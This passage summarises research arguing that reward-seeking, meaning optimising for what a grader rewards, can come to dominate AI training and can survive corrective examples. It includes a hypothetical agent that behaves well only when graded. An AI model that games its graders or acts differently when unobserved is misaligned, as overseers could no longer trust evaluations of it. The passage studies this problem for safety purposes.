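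*Physics of RL* develops the idea with equations and simulations. In its model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. This result assumes that thinking about the grader gives an initial advantage and that the habit carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. The post doesn't test these assumptions on a language model. One commenter points out that arithmetic carries over well and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favor useful general skills too, which is why Huang and colleagues recommend it.

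When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers usually add training examples in which that lesson leads to failure. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will eliminate reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also do well on the new examples. If the conference rubric gave more weight to reporting the unconfirmed speaker, an honest agent and a reward-seeking one would both learn to report it. They might behave differently only in a real office, where nobody grades the report.
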